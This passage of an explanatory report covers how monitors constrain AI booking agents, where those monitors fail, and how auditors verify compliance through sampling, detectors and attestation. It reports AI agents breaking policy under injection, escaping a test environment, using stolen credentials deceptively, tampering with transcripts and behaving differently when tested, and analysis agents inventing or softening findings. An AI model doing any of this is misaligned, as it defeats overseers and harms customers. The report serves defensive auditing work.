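| ContrAgent | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% → 2% of forbidden tasks | 64% → 90% of permitted tasks | 0.14 seconds per task, compared with no rules at all |

The time figures for Qwen3-32B are averages over the shop and airline tests.

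The AgentSpec results come from teams promoting rival systems, who translated the rules into AgentSpec's format themselves. AgentSpec's designers might have got better results. In one comparison, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, completing 39% of the airline tasks within the rules with Qwen3-32B, compared with 36% for Agent-C. ContrAgent grew out of Sponsio Labs' software, and two of its three designers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs.

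Stronger models gain less from Agent-C on ordinary tasks. Agent-C stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from breaking the airline's rules, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 42% to 44%. The benefit was clearer in the 17 shop tasks with hostile customers, where the model carried out the harmful actions in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it.

Much of Soteria's gain in completed tasks seems to come from the plan, which told the agent which change to make. In the shop tests, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required a change. It often collected all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human.

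GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks when it had verified plans but no monitor. Adding the monitor eliminated all of them and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. However, when He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with fewer planning attempts, the full system averaged 51%, compared with 48% for AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What "100% conformance" means

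He et al. and Kamath et al. both report 100% conformance on every model they tested, meaning that no tool call passing through their monitors broke a written formula. Both teams counted violations against the same formulas they enforced, so a correctly built monitor should score 100%. The result is evidence that the software worked, but it can't reveal a mistake in the formulas, such as the one in the airline's compensation rule. An outsider would also need proof that the monitor was running.

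The figure also doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks. Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the airline's rules in every task but completed fewer than half of the tasks.

SOPBench provides a more independent check because it has its own labels for which tasks the policy forbids. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded traces from 23 models that were unsafe by these labels, and ContrAgent caught 75% of them. With perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded, it still caught only 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their contracts did not cover the remaining violations.

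### Where monitors fail

A monitor on the booking tools can't check what the agent tells a customer. Xiao and colleagues examined recorded prompt injection attacks on 22 models and found that ContrAgent's general rules would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed the agent's answer. Similarly, if an agent can run its own code, the monitor may detect a single call to run a program but not the network requests the program then makes, so the airline also needs controls on the computer and the network.

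The monitor can also give the wrong result when its data is wrong or outdated. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data behind the tools while the agent works. At a real airline, staff and other systems change reservations all the time. The agent might confirm at 9:00 that a passenger has not flown and cancel her reservation at 9:05, after she has boarded. The trace would satisfy the formula even though the cancellation broke the policy. The airline could prevent this by having the database check her status and cancel the reservation in a single operation, but that would not help if the database itself was wrong.

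Steps that are each permitted can add up to harm. The agent that upgraded a ticket so that it could cancel it used two tools it was allowed to use. Zhang and colleagues built a gate that tracks the steps of a project and refuses any step that is cancelled, already done or not yet allowed. One version still lets the agent take allowed steps that nobody requested. A stricter version also refuses unrequested steps, but it relies on a language model to work out what the user requested. Running totals can catch some harmful combinations, such as split refunds, but someone has to foresee which combinations matter.

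Several agents can together break a limit that each one obeys. Suppose two booking agents handle RES123 at the same moment, each with its own monitor. Each monitor sees no earlier refund and allows £180, so the airline pays out £360. A shared total in the database would prevent this if the database handled one refund at a time. It is harder to write a rule against agents that divide up a harmful task, because each agent's trace may look harmless. ContrAgent treats other agents' actions as part of an agent's surroundings and leaves how to divide rules among several agents to future work.

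Monitoring can also make an agent less useful, mostly when the rules depend on judgement. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent attempted 949 tasks in which attackers tried to misdirect it. A small language model acting as a gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it also blocked 78% of calls and reduced task completion from 25% to 18%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

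Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran 389 tasks both with and without the stricter gate. The gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on. ContrAgent's results come from recorded attacks, so they don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

Precise rules tend to interfere less with permitted tasks. On SOPBench, a model that had never seen the rules completed 91% of the permitted tasks, and ContrAgent reduced this only to 90%. Most of the drop was in healthcare tasks, where the agent received an explanation of the block and a chance to retry but gave up. A second language model used as a judge prevented as many forbidden actions as ContrAgent, but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted tasks.

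Zhang and colleagues found that their gate raised a large model's success rate on airline tasks from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due, the smaller model did worse with the gate than with no help.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Ray places monitors like these within a larger programme called "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts:

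- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that world model.

Soteria does this on a small scale. Its descriptions of the tools serve as the world model, its formulas are the specification, and Dafny is the verifier. If the proof succeeds, every path through the plan follows the rules, provided the tools behave as described. The larger aim is to give such guarantees for much more capable systems and against much broader harms.

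The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for harms of that kind. To prove that an agent will not harm anyone, engineers would have to describe how people respond to it, what other software does and which weaknesses that software contains. A proof does not cover anything the model leaves out. If engineers had modelled the package server in OpenAI's test environment as a machine that could only supply software, a verifier might have correctly proved from that model that the agents could not reach the internet. The real agents would still have reached it through that server.

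Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model can leave uncertain events open, as long as the proof holds whichever way they turn out. For example, the airline doesn't need to know whether a customer will ask for a second refund if it can prove that the total refunded stays within the fare either way. The system can also stop when results contradict its model, as Soteria does when a tool behaves unexpectedly.

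This reply is convincing where the operator controls almost everything that matters, as the airline does with refunds in its own database, but much weaker for an agent with access to the open internet. A model that allowed for every unknown weakness in every system the agent can reach would rule out most useful actions, and an unexpected result may appear only after the damage is done. The airline might be able to prove that its agent never refunds more than the fare, but it has no comparable way to prove that the agent will never strand a passenger.

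## How can an outsider verify that an agent kept to its rules?

An outsider can check whether the airline's booking agent kept to its rules by testing the agent, reading a sample of its real traces, or asking for attestation. Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a particular program or model ran on particular inputs.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
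| Tests | How often the agent breaks a rule under test conditions | Whether real customers, data and tools resemble the test |
| Real traces | How often the agent broke a rule in the recorded sessions | Whether the record is complete and the sample fair |
| Attestation | Which model and which rules ran on a given input | Whether the rules were right, and what happened elsewhere |

### How much a clean sample proves

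Suppose an auditor examines *n* runs of the agent and finds no violation. If *p* is the true share of runs that break the rule, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

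*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an auditor checks a random sample of *n* actions and finds no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of samples of that size would contain a violation.

After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 0.1%, so an agent that handles a million requests might still break the rule 1,000 times. The auditor would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million. One violation in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1,600 in a million. The airline can't restore the lower bound by fixing the fault and discarding the bad run, because nobody has yet tested the repaired agent.

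Runs are seldom fully independent. Imagine that the 3,000 runs consist of 30 invented customers, each played 100 times. If the agent treats a given customer the same way every time, the auditor has learned about only 30 situations, and the bound is close to 10%. For cases in between, survey statisticians estimate an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per customer and *ρ* is the correlation between runs with the same customer, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

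Agents that communicate are an extreme case, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because one agent's breach can lead hundreds of others to join in.

The bound also applies only to the version the auditor examined. If the developer updates the model after 2,000 of the 3,000 runs, only the last 1,000 are direct evidence about the new version, and the bound triples to 0.3%. A change in customers can matter as much as a change in the model, because an agent that behaved well with ordinary travellers may behave differently once fraudsters discover it.

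This assumes that the auditor drew the runs at random. An airline that picks the traces itself can leave out the bad ones, and even an honest selection can mislead. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. Because it had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, they were suitable for studying how the attack worked but not for estimating what share of agents took part. Wijk and colleagues later received an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

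The airline could avoid this problem by committing to a complete list of sessions, for instance with a hash-chained log, before it learns which ones the auditor will check. The auditor would then draw session numbers at random. It might also ask for every refund above a certain amount, since a random sample could easily contain none of them.

An auditor can't tell from such a log alone whether anything is missing, so they also need a second record to compare with the traces, such as the bank's list of refunds. The Hugging Face investigators used the message board as their second record. They picked 100 of its messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but because many transcripts had gaps, they believed they held records of only a little over 90% of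 it.

When a rule can be written as a formula, such as a limit on refunds, software can check every trace and the auditor does not need to sample. The auditor's confidence then depends on whether the formula is right and the record is complete. Sampling matters most for rules that require judgement, such as a ban on misleading customers, because someone has to read the conversations.

### When software reads the logs

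An auditor can't read a million conversations, so they may have a language model flag suspicious ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of clean conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean traces | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All traces | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

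Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, which is 0.9%. Clean traces are so much more common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean trace in 11,000.

The detector is still useful, because about one in 112 flagged traces contains a violation, compared with one in 10,000 of all traces. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the list to about 181 traces, 81 of them with real violations, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. Two language models may well make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

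The auditor also has to find out how many violations the detector misses. She could plant 100 known violations among the traces and count how many it flags. If it flags 90, its true success rate on violations of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. It may do worse on violations that an agent has tried to hide. Wijk and colleagues' detector missed some of the falsified tool calls, including those of the agent that had set up the main message board. The wording of the question also affected the results. By the detector's count, at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, were around 50%.

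The investigators used AI agents for much of their analysis. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

In a more worrying case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that analysed the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the analysis, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

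Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described such output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. Better prompts improved the results somewhat. The investigators' experience suggests that an auditor can use AI agents to find passages for a person to read, but should be wary of relying on them to conclude that nothing went wrong.

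### Why a test result may not carry over

Tests let an auditor create rare or dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen to a real customer. But models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is not conclusive. Even a model that does not change its behaviour during tests may face harder conditions in use than the tests included.

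Tests of whether an agent follows rules can be unrealistic in the same ways as tests of ability, where the problem is best documented. METR's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time people take. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that these tasks are unrealistic, citing differences from real work that METR acknowledged. Software can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few punish mistakes. Similarly, in a rule-following test with simulated airline passengers, no one loses anything if the agent cancels the wrong flight, and no rival tries to mislead the agent being tested.

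METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that METR hired programmers and timed them, as Understanding AI explains, and this becomes slower and more expensive as models master longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, with too few hard tasks to separate the best models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

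Another difficulty is that some work has no clear right answer. METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strong results on tasks that software can score are therefore weak evidence of the judgement a booking agent needs to explain a passenger's options fairly.

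High reliability is hard to measure too. METR does not report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because it would need many more very short tasks. Under the 3/*n* bound, an auditor needs about 300 independent successes to support a claim of 99% reliability. An airline would want its agent to break rules far less often than once in 100 requests.

Records of real use can reveal serious problems with particular tasks that an average score hides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of task, agents working on their own succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve the company's models. An auditor of the booking agent should similarly report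 results for cancellations, refunds and complaints separately.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is his own and covers only success at work inside two companies, so it can't show whether tests also understate how often agents break rules. But it shows why an auditor should compare test results with real traces. If the booking agent broke a rule in 0.1% of tests but 1% of its first month's conversations, the airline would know that the tests had missed something.

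### Proving which model and which rules ran

An audit is of little use to a passenger if the airline later puts a different agent into service. Cryptography can address this, starting with a signed commitment. Before the audit, the airline calculates

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ model ‖ policy)

where *H* is a hash function, as in the chained log, and *r* is a long random number. The airline signs *c* and publishes it, but keeps the rest secret. Without *r*, an outsider could guess the policy's wording and check the guess if she already had the model. An auditor who later receives all three can recalculate *c* and confirm that neither the model nor the policy has changed. But the commitment doesn't show that the airline ever used them.

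A trusted execution environment can supply that evidence. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for auditors and developers who do not trust each other:

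1. The protected area starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. A signed attestation links the public key to that software.
2. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test and its data. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt them.
3. That software runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the software publishes the statement in a public log.
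5. When someone later uses the model in a protected area, she can receive a signed statement linking her prompt and the reply to the audited model.

The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer, who never sees the test questions, can't train the model to pass them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use statements from such an audit in court to prove that an audited model was driving. An airline could use them in a dispute over a cancelled booking.

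They tested the idea with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, full model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

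A token is a word or part of a word. By these figures, the protected area cost about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without protection relative to a graphics processor. They expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times. When they wrote, that protection did not work across several graphics processors, which ruled out the largest models.

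The prototype used a compressed model because the protected area had too little memory for the full one. The hardware can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The scores suggest that their behaviour differs somewhat, so an audit of the compressed model would be imperfect evidence about the full model.

Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon, which made the hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack this kind of hardware. Repeating the audit on different manufacturers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, since breaking any one system could expose both the model and the test.

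A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret that makes it true. For the booking agent, the statement could be: "I know weights *w* and a number *r* such that *H*(*r* ‖ *w*) = *c*, and a model with weights *w* turns input *x* into output *y*." Anyone could check the proof against the published *c* without seeing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe an existing system for producing such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own prototype, which produced fewer than two tokens a second. That would be impractical for a busy booking agent.

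Zero-knowledge proofs may be more practical for checking logs. To show that every refund in a committed log stayed within the fare, the airline would only have to prove some additions and comparisons, which take far less computation than running a language model. The auditor would not need to see any passenger's name.

None of these methods can show that a rule was good. Hardware could correctly attest that the agent applied the faulty compensation formula to every claim, including those the airline overpaid. It would also attest to a decision based on a wrong fare in the database, since the agent received that fare as input.

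Attestation also cannot show that the log is complete. The airline could run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server and leave its actions out of the log. The airline could make this harder by having its refund system accept only requests signed with a key kept inside the protected area. A copy running elsewhere could then not issue refunds, though it could still give customers false information. The auditor would need to check that the refund system refused all other requests.

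### What an auditor can conclude with different access

An auditor with query-only access, often called black-box access, can send the agent requests and see its replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this much access, because the replies are concrete evidence about the particular system. The auditor can also easily repeat queries and test situations that have not yet arisen. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

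An auditor who can only send queries to the booking agent could show that it sometimes offers refunds the policy forbids, and estimate how often it does so in tests. The auditor would still not know what the agent did last month, or whether it made a wrong tool call while replying politely.

Investigators can answer those questions from logs, but not others. The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, but they could not query the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could reconstruct much of what the agents did, but could not rerun them under different conditions. METR wants such investigations to determine, among other things, whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.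 The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

Internal access can help investigators explain why an agent misbehaved and whether a repair will work. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes address the cause. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Mother Jones reports that, for such experiments, METR would ideally have the same access as an employee to code and infrastructure, including the training code.

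| Access | Finding about the booking agent that it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The agent offered a forbidden refund in 12 of 3,000 test conversations | What it did with real customers, and why |
| Complete logs | The agent issued 40 forbidden refunds last month | What it would do in new situations, and why it broke the rule |
| Internal access, with logs and queries | A change in training made forbidden refunds more likely, and reversing it reduced them | Rare failures that nobody has tested or recorded |

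Readers of an auditor's report usually see less of the evidence than the auditor did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. An audited company could also publish a signed cryptographic commitment to the full evidence. This would reveal nothing about the contents, but a regulator or second evaluator who later obtained the files could confirm that they were the ones the first evaluator had seen.
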